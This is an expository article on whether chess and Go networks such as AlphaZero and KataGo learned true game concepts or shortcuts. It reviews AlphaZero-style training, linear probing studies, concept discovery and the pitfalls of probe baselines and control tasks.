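# Testing whether game-playing networks have learned the right concepts: probes, shortcuts and rare failures in chess and Go

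## Value networks, concepts and shortcuts

A value network is a neural network, or part of one, that estimates the result of a game from a position. Strong chess and Go programs depend on such estimates. Chess programmers used to write the rules for them by hand, adding up points for pieces, pawn structure and king safety. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned to make its estimates from games it played against itself, and many programs have since copied its design. Training adjusts the network until its estimates for the positions it is given fit the results of the games, without any definition of a safe king or a doomed group of stones.

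A value network's estimates may match game results because the network computes the property that decides the game, or because it relies on something easier to compute that agrees with this property in nearly every training position. Ordinary play seldom reveals which, because it seldom reaches the positions where the two differ.

### How an AlphaZero-style program works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which has a single neural network with two output heads. Given a position s, the policy head returns p, a probability for each move, and the value head returns v, an estimate of the expected result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Both heads share one body. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a chess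 version whose body has 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, the network's internal activity, from the previous layer's output, and both heads use the last layer's numbers as input.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It searches. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and averages the resulting value into every position along the line. One such pass is a visit, and AlphaZero made 800 of them for each move of its training games. At every fork the program has to pick a move to follow. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's design. KataGo follows the move c with the highest value of

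V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high values. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has visited little. When the allotted visits are used up, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

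In training the program plays both sides, which is what "self-play" means. Each position then carries two labels: the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move, and π, the share of the visits that the search gave to each move. AlphaZero's training adjusts the network's parameters θ, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + k‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict how games end, the second trains the policy head to match how the search distributed its visits, and the third keeps the parameters small. New games use the updated network, so each round of search starts from better guesses than the last.

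The value head gets much less information from each game than the policy head. The policy head trains on a new set of visit counts at every position, while the value head gets, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo's main training run drew about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so about 57 positions shared each result. If Black lost because of a misjudged corner, the result doesn't identify the corner as the cause. KataGo reduces this problem with an extra output that predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end, so training can trace the error to where it occurred.

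### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds, White adds a few points to compensate for moving second, and the higher total wins.

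An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a white group has only one eye, a single point, Black can fill all the liberties outside, play into the eye last and capture everything. Two separate eyes defeat this plan. A black stone in either one would have no liberty of its own, and the white group would still have the other eye, so Black can never take the last liberty. A group that the opponent cannot capture is alive. (Some groups also live without eyes, in stand-offs where whichever side attacks first loses its own stones.)

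In the middle of a game, most groups have no finished eyes. Calling such a group alive means that its owner has an answer to every attack. Checking this can take a long calculation, but sometimes counting liberties is enough. When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack eyes, each side races to fill the other's liberties. In the simplest such race, a side with four liberties loses to a side with five even if it moves first. If both sides have four, whoever moves first wins.

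The goal in chess is checkmate, an attack on the king that no move can stop. Material is the total worth of a player's pieces, by convention 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. King safety is less precisely defined, but means roughly how exposed the king is to attack. Material is easier to compute and usually the better guide, but a player who is a queen ahead still loses if checkmate comes next move. AlphaZero seems to have learned material first and king safety later. When McGrath and colleagues predicted its value output from a list of human concepts, material was the dominant predictor early in training, and king safety became important only relatively late.

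### Concepts and shortcuts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function of the position that a person specifies in advance. One of their examples returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. To test whether a network has a concept right, the concept must also be a function c(s) that has a definite correct value in every legal position s. The bishop example meets this requirement. So does "White can capture this group whatever Black does", even though working out the value may take an enormous search. King safety as chess engines score it does not, because each engine has its own formula and no formula is the true one. "White can force checkmate within three moves" meets the requirement and covers part of what players mean when they call a king unsafe.

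A shortcut is a function f(s) that equals c(s) on almost all training positions but differs from it on some legal ones. In Go, if c is "the opponent cannot capture this group", f could be "the group is large and has many liberties". Such groups usually live, but the rules allow a group with a dozen liberties, one eye and no way to escape. For that group, f gives "safe" and c gives "dead".

The term comes from work on image recognition and language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other corners. The network did well on new pictures made the same way but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their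 locations. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Telling these rules apart requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". This is less of a problem in board games, where the rules determine c(s) regardless of what anyone intended. However, the value head is trained to predict the average result of games between two copies of the same program, not the result of perfect play. If neither copy sees that a group can be captured, the group survives, its owner wins, and the mistake is reinforced in training. In such a case f predicts the training results better than c does, and more training of the same kind will not help.

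### Why training tolerates a shortcut

Even with correct labels the pressure against a shortcut can be slight. KataGo's value head gives probabilities for a win and a loss, and its training loss is the cross-entropy: if the network gave probability q to the result that occurred, the position costs −ln q, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a shortcut fails on 0.1% of training positions and that the network gives the true result a probability of 1% on each of them. Each failure costs −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all positions, the shortcut adds

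0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046 nats

to the loss. For comparison, take positions in which the better side really does win 80% of the time. A perfectly calibrated network still pays 0.50 nats on average there, over a hundred times as much, because the results are uncertain. KataGo trained on batches of 256 positions, so a failure of this sort would turn up in roughly one batch out of four. If the other positions were all of the 80% kind, chance alone would shift the average loss from batch to batch by about 0.035 nats, which is seven or eight times the cost of the shortcut.

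AlphaZero's squared error gives a similar figure. If the network predicts a 1% chance of winning and a 99% chance of losing, v = −0.98, so an actual win gives a squared error of 1.98², about 3.9, and raises the average by 0.0039. Squared error can never exceed 4 for a position, while cross-entropy keeps rising as the network grows more confident in the wrong result.

Training can still correct a shortcut, because a consistent error doesn't average out over millions of positions as chance variation does. If the shortcut fails in 0.1% of positions, a run the size of KataGo's would contain about 241,000 failures, each producing a large correction, and that may well be enough. If it fails in one position in a million, the run would contain only about 241 failures, perhaps from a few dozen games, and correcting all of them would improve the average loss by less than 0.000005 nats. Training would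 gain more from almost any other small improvement to the network, particularly if the true concept takes many layers to compute.

### Four claims about a concept

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The examples in the table are invented. In each of the first three, the claim in that row is true but the claim in the next row is false.

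| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe, meaning a small model trained to predict the concept from the network's internal activity, can read it. | Go: a probe tells correctly which groups are alive in ordinary games and goes wrong on rare shapes. |
| General | What the probe reads stays correct on rare positions. | Chess: a probe reads the number of pawns correctly on any board, but altering the stored number leaves the value estimate unchanged. |
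| Used | The network's computation depends on the concept. | Chess: the estimate drops when a king is exposed, but an extra rook keeps it at "winning" in a position where checkmate is unavoidable. |
| Decisive | The concept determines the output. | Go: moving one stone turns a living group into a dead one, and the estimate goes from a win to a loss. |

The order is for convenience. A network can use a concept that a simple probe fails to read, if the layers store it in a complicated form. It can also use a feature that is not general. Suppose an experimenter alters the activity that a probe reads as "alive" and the value estimate changes. The network depends on that activity, but the activity may carry the shortcut f rather than the concept c, and nobody could tell which from ordinary positions.

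Some concepts are general because the programmer put them into the input. Along with the stones, KataGo's network receives markers for groups with one, two or three liberties, for stones that can be captured in a ladder (a forced chase across the board), and for "pass-alive" areas, which stay safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. Finding any of these concepts inside the network shows little about what it learned. The markers also do not cover everything the game requires. They do not distinguish four liberties from twelve, and because being pass-alive is a much stricter condition than being alive, the network must learn to determine whether an ordinary group will survive.

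Real networks can compute the right answer in an earlier layer and still not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracks how the preferred move changes from layer to layer in six networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, over 10,000 puzzles. All six networks have "forgotten" puzzles, for which an earlier layer ranks the solution first but the final output does not. The top choice can also change between layers in puzzles that a network solves. In one of these, a knight sacrifice leading to checkmate became the top choice at layer 6 with a probability of 26.7%, fell behind another check in layers 9 and 10, and finished first at 87.5%. These results concern moves, not value estimates, and a layer that ranks the right move first does not prove that later layers use that ranking.

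### Why playing strength settles none of the claims

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 champion among conventional chess programs, and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. A program that wins while examining so few positions must have good estimates for most of them. However, the match is evidence only of how good the estimates are on average, and it tested the network and the search together.

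Search can correct for a wrong estimate, so a program can play the right move even when its value head misjudges the position. Suppose the value head rates a doomed group as safe. As the search goes deeper, some lines reach the point where the opponent fills the group's last liberty and captures it. The value head evaluates the resulting board correctly because the group is gone. These low values reduce V(c) for the careless move, and visits shift towards a move that saves the group.

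In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) measured how far this repair goes. An expert player picked out the last position from which KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost after misjudging a large ring-shaped group. With 1,600 visits, KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. But in five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

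The selection rule is one reason search can miss a refutation for so long. Wu assigns an unvisited move a provisional value up to 0.2 below that of the position it is played from. With the constants in Wu's paper, if the moves already explored look no better or worse than expected, a position needs about 35,000 visits before the search first tries a move with a policy probability of 0.1%. If the move lies several turns ahead, only a fraction of the program's visits reach that position.

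Switching the search off and letting the policy head play alone would stop the search from repairing the network's errors. Wang and colleagues judge that KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals even then. But rare positions would still hardly affect results. If a fault makes a program lose one game in a thousand that it would otherwise win, its score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. This is about 0.7 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, on which a gap of 36 points means winning roughly 55% of games. Wu's 400-game matches between KataGo and a rival program measured the difference between them to within about 36 points either way. Detecting the fault from results alone would take something like a million games, and more if the opponent had the same fault and also lost games because of it.

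These calculations assume an opponent that does not search for the fault. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that does, a program that learned only to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing well above human strength, but it loses to human amateurs.

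## What probing found inside chess and Go networks

AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 unlabeled numbers at each layer. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups looked for meaningful concepts in chess and Go networks, mostly with probes. They found good evidence that many concepts can be decoded, but much less evidence that these concepts are general, that the networks use them, or that they are decisive.

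### Building a linear probe

A probe needs a concept c(s) that a computer can evaluate for many thousands of positions, for instance whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Compute c(s) for every position in a large collection.
2. Run the network on each position and record its activity z at one layer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
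3. Fit a linear formula that predicts c(s) from z.
4. Score the formula on positions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

For concepts that take a range of values, McGrath and colleagues used the formula w·z + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the layer and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts they passed the same sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. In both cases they chose the weights to minimise

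mean of (prediction − c(s))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most weights therefore end up at zero, and the probe relies on a small part of the layer. The probe is this simple because a powerful one could compute the concept from the locations of the pieces, even if the network never did.

For a concept with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For a yes-or-no concept, the test set has equal numbers of each answer, and the score is twice the fraction the probe gets right, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

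A high score means little without something to compare it with. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input, which they call layer 0, and to the network before any training. The untrained network matters because it already spreads 7,616 input numbers over 16,384, and that alone could make a concept easier to fit. If a probe does well at layer 10 of the trained network and badly in both comparisons, training has made the concept easier to read. As a further check they fitted probes to random numbers in place of a concept, and these scored zero everywhere. (Control tasks, a stricter version of this check, give the probe arbitrary labels that it could memorise.)

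### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8. These were its total score and its separate scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, in versions for each side and each phase of the game. The team programmed another 116 concepts itself, mostly more specific ones, including forks, pins, possible captures and many features of the pawn structure.

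The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the team fitted each probe to up to 100,000 positions and, for concepts with a range of values, tested it on another 30,000. Because the positions and labels stayed the same, any change in a probe's score between saved copies of the network had to come from the network.

The training run lasted a million steps. For many concepts, the probes did poorly at every layer until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. The probes for Stockfish's total score followed this pattern. They began to predict it after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. In the trained network, most probe scores rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results.

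There were several exceptions. When judging whether a network has the right concept, it matters which of these labels follow from the rules of chess.

| Concept | Do the rules fix its value? | Probe results in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces on one side | Yes | Readable at every layer, including the raw input |
| The player to move can capture the opponent's queen | Yes | Accuracy rises over the early layers and becomes high |
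| The opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn | Yes | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Own pawns on squares of the same colour as the side's only bishop | Yes | Low even at the best layer |
| Stockfish's total score | No | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Stockfish's threats score | No | Peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |

The mate threat is the most interesting of these because detecting it requires considering the opponent's possible moves and what would follow from them. The probe uses only the network's activity, not AlphaZero's search, so McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. The gradual rise also makes sense because each layer passes information only between nearby squares, so following a bishop across the board takes several layers. When the team broke each layer's activity into recurring patterns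 without using labels, one pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares.

The drop in the threats score may mean that later layers use the information about threats and then discard it, or that they keep it in a form that a linear probe misses. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the network never computed it.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because the probes are penalized for using many weights. Most of the concepts they could not read involve pawns, and a few scored near zero throughout. The network may not compute these concepts, or the penalty may hide them, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe may need many weights to track them. The penalty clearly hid the difference between the two sides' piece counts. Each count is readable from the raw input, so subtracting one from the other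 gives a linear formula for the difference, yet the sparse probes could predict it only after the network was trained. A low score on a pawn concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the final network. They picked out the worst 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They attribute this to how the two programs divide work between search and evaluation. Stockfish's search plays out a series of captures before it applies the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures still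 to come.

If that is right, the probe missed its label in these positions because the network had information about the game that the label left out. This is a single example, but the team didn't pick it from many attempts. It was the first combination of concept, layer and saved network they examined. It does show a problem with labels that rely on an engine's judgement. Whether a queen can be captured has a definite answer, but when the probe's total score differs from Stockfish's, the difference alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

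### Concepts and AlphaZero's value estimates

Probes say nothing about what the value head does with a concept. To get at this, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction and fitted the value estimate v to a list of concepts:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c holds the concept values, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. When c held only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the conventional piece values after about 128,000 training steps. When c instead held six of Stockfish's broader scores, the weights for material and space (a measure of safe central squares) were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000.

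The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, found a similar order of learning by studying games between copies of AlphaZero saved at different points in training. He did this before seeing the other results. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The copy from step 64,000 then beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. The main difference he saw was the later copy's understanding of king safety in imbalanced positions.

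The fitted weights show which scores tend to rise and fall with the value estimate, but not whether the network computes the estimate from those scores. King safety would get a positive weight even if the value head used another quantity closely related to it.

The study gives strong evidence that many concepts are decodable, including some that require looking a move ahead. It doesn't establish that the concepts are general, because the test positions came from the same collection of human games as the training positions. A probe that read a shortcut would still pass if the shortcut held in ordinary games. (Later researchers tried chess probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.) On whether the network uses the concepts, McGrath and colleagues write that "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself". A confounder is a different quantity that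 correlates with the concept, such as a shortcut.

### Go commentary as a source of labels

Many Go concepts, such as "influence" (the long-range effect of stones) and "good shape", are hard to label automatically because nobody has written a reliable rule for them. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human commentary instead in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments, from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer project that ran until 2016. Players submitted games to it for review by someone of higher rank. Tomlin and colleagues chose the 30 most frequent Go terms and labelled each position by whether its comment contained each term. They also wrote rules that detect walls, eyes, cuts (moves that keep two enemy groups apart) and ladders directly on the board.

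They probed two policy networks. The first learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at about the level of a strong club player on a public server. Its input marked the stones by colour and number of liberties. The second was ELF OpenGo, a far stronger open-source program trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. Its input included part of the game's history. The team fitted a separate probe to each layer of each network for every term and pattern.

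The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen position with the label above a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer for each label, probes for the four patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while probes for the Go terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70. The highest-scoring term was "pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, with 0.91 in both networks. "Eye" scored 0.67 and 0.73, and "alive" scored 0.63 and 0.67.

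The patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers, and most of the terms from the middle or late layers. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions similar to those people write about. The Go terms were also clearly more predictable than ordinary words used for comparison, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one. But one ordinary word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above most of the Go terms, presumably because it tends to appear in certain kinds of position.

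The label "alive" records whether a reviewer used the word. Reviewers don't mention the obvious, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. A position may contain several living groups while the comment is about something else. The probe has to predict what a reviewer found worth saying, which limits its score even if the network judges every group perfectly, so the low score for "alive" is not evidence that these networks are bad at telling living groups from dead ones.

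Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns, which the paper connects with the known difficulty that Go programs have with them. But its rule marks a point as a ladder when a group has one liberty left and would have exactly two after a stone is played there. The label doesn't depend on whether the group eventually escapes or dies, so the probe did not test the hard part of a ladder, which is working out that result.

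Scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97 across terms, despite the large difference in the networks' playing strength. This suggests that much of the variation in scores comes from how predictable each word is in commentary.

The study supports the claim that the four patterns can be decoded from the networks, but the evidence is weak for most of the Go terms. It offers no evidence on whether the networks use any of these patterns or terms, and Tomlin and colleagues don't suggest that it does. A study of the board game Hex from the same period did compare probes with play. Because Tomlin and colleagues treated both programs as policy networks, their results also don't show how a value head treats an eye or a ladder.

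### New concepts from AlphaZero

A probe trained on labels can only find concepts that people have already thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. They represented each concept as a direction in a layer's activity, given by a list of weights v like a probe's, but derived the weights from AlphaZero's search instead of from labels.

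At a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at a position along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity at the matching position along a rejected line. The method looks for a v with few non-zero weights such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step along the two lines. Such a v marks something that the chosen plan has more of than the alternative. For plans whose purpose is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the team used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

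Many of the directions this procedure finds are useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The team took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of the positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only directions that could be reconstructed more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

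The grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part in an experiment. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores, counting a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

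| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to support a stronger claim. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The experiment had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

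One puzzle illustrates these concepts. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better in that line if Black has made the pawn move and is losing otherwise, because the pawn move weakens the defences of Black's king. Material is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

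Schut and colleagues also tested what happens inside the network, which the experiment with grandmasters does little to show. They used labelled puzzles on strategic themes to find a direction in the network's activity for each theme, then pushed the activity a small distance along it. The policy head then chose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was larger for directions that had fitted their labels well. This is evidence that the policy depends on activity along those directions, and therefore that the network uses the themes.

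The case is weaker for the newly discovered concepts. They are decodable in that a direction in the network's activity separates chosen plans from rejected ones, and another network can learn something from the positions that direction picks out. But nobody can state a rule c(s) for them, so we cannot say what a correct reading would be or check whether the direction stays correct on rare positions.

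### A Go value estimate split into combinations of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied how the estimate from KataGo's value network depends on particular stones, without examining the network's internal activity. From a board that KataGo had reached by playing itself, they selected five white and five black stones and kept the rest fixed. Each of the ten stones could be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the board. For each version they recorded White's advantage as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability that White wins.

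The effect of a combination is the part of the advantage that appears only when all its stones are present. For two stones, a and b, it is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

where v is White's advantage with those stones on the board. If each stone adds the same amount whether or not the other is there, the result is zero. Larger combinations follow the same pattern with more terms. Zhou and colleagues added a second type of effect, which appears when at least one stone of a set is present, and looked for the split between the two types that leaves the fewest large effects. They also corrected for boards with many more stones of one colour, where the estimate levels off near a certain win or loss.

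Any function of ten stones can be written exactly as a sum of such effects, so the effects were bound to add up to KataGo's output. The experiment tested whether a few would be enough. Over 50 boards, more than 90% of the effects were small, but a single board still usually needed 100 to 250 effects, too many for a person to learn from. The team therefore chose 50 groups of stones with guidance from professional players and calculated how much each group contributed to White's advantage. They gave each group a share of every effect that involved all the group's stones, in proportion to how many of the effect's stones were in the group.

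Some results agreed with professional understanding. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a shape lowered the shape's contribution, and the professionals judged the stone a wasted move. Other results baffled the professionals. In another game, one set of four stones contributed +1.34 to White's advantage, while a set that shared three of those stones contributed −1.71. On an otherwise even board, contributions of that size would move White's winning chances to about 79% and 15%, respectively.

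Zhou and colleagues present the conflicts as possible new insights into Go, but they could equally be mistakes by KataGo or products of the method. Taking stones off a board creates positions that no game would reach, and the network's estimates for them may be unreliable in ways that don't matter in play. The professionals also co-wrote the paper, so their verdicts are not an independent check.

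Of the four claims, the study comes closest to supporting "used", since it shows that KataGo's value estimate changes with particular combinations of stones. But a combination of stones on one board isn't a concept, because the same three stones may belong to a living group in one game and a dead one in another. The calculation doesn't show whether the network responds to that difference. To decide whether the professionals or KataGo judged the puzzling shapes better, we would need the correct result of each position, which neither could provide.

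## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A powerful enough probe can compute a concept that the network never computed, because the board position determines the value of every concept that the rules define. In the extreme case, a probe could reconstruct the position from the layer's activity and then search every continuation. It would score 100% on any network whose layer preserves the full position, including one with random parameters, and the score would reflect only the probe's own search.

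Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a layer of a language model cannot hold more information about a property than the input does, because the layer's activity is a function of the input. If no two inputs produce the same activity, the layer holds exactly as much. They concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one gives a lower estimate. They also conceded that, in one sense, probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

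The usual reply is that probing should measure how much work remains to extract a concept. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which carries the same information about its topic as the plain text but is less useful because it still has to be decrypted. The paper therefore defines information relative to a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones, and measures it by how well the best probe in that family can predict the concept. On this view, "decodable" means decodable by a certain kind of probe, and a linear probe tests whether the network has computed everything except a final weighted sum.

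*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using the least powerful probe that works, and comparing its results with what it could have achieved without relying on the network.

### Raw-board and untrained-network baselines

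McGrath and colleagues compared their chess probes with probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. Probes on an untrained network can be almost as accurate as probes on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted linear probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. On the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, the probe was 96.6% accurate. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, keeping only its representations of single words, accuracy was 96.3%.

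Subtracting a baseline can also hide something important. Suppose a layer in a Go network stores only the exceptions to a rule about liberties, marking the few groups that look safe but are doomed. A probe on that layer alone would do badly, because the layer carries no information about ordinary groups, and a probe on the liberties would beat it easily. Hewitt and colleagues' remedy, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes:

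gain = accuracy from B and the layer together − accuracy from B alone

This method measures what the layer adds to the word alone. In RoBERTa, another language model, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers, but this method found that the information the word alone does not reveal persisted much deeper into the network.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes this further by placing each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

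(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's tests uses Othello, a game in which each move places a disc and flips any lines of opposing discs that it traps. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The probes classify each square as black, white or empty. The ceiling is 100% accuracy, because the moves determine the board. The floor is the accuracy achievable from simple inputs alone, so it depends on which inputs Garg allows. The move number and the square's location give 62%. Adding who placed a disc on the square and how long ago raises the floor to 80%, still without computing any flips. A nonlinear probe with 89% accuracy closes 72% of the gap between the lower floor and the ceiling, but only 45% of the gap between the higher floor and the ceiling. A researcher who had not thought of the richer inputs would therefore have overestimated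 what the network had learned.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were concerned about probes that memorise. A probe with many parameters might learn a table of words and their usual parts of speech, using the layer only to identify the word. Their control task measures this ability. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing in English connects the words to these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the table. They then defined

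selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on random labels

Three probes on ELMo's first layer had almost the same accuracy on real parts of speech, but their selectivity differed greatly.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

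The large nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity also distinguishes the trained and untrained networks, which had nearly the same accuracy. A linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network's random layers, where individual words were easier to identify.

Control tasks don't transfer directly to board games. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Whole positions have the same problem. A probe can memorise a word's random label and use it again when the word recurs, but a middle-game position in Go hardly ever recurs.

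In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a substitute control for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. They kept the true labels but scrambled the boards, moving the contents of each cell to another cell in the same way on every board. The scrambled boards carry the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The control score is the accuracy of a new probe fitted to the network's activity on these boards.

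A more basic objection is that Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 by comparing ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix to the model's input and has the model itself produce the label. The prefix method scored 74.5% on random labels with the trained model but only 7.7% with a randomly initialised one. A nonlinear probe scored 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with the randomly initialised one. Success on random labels therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

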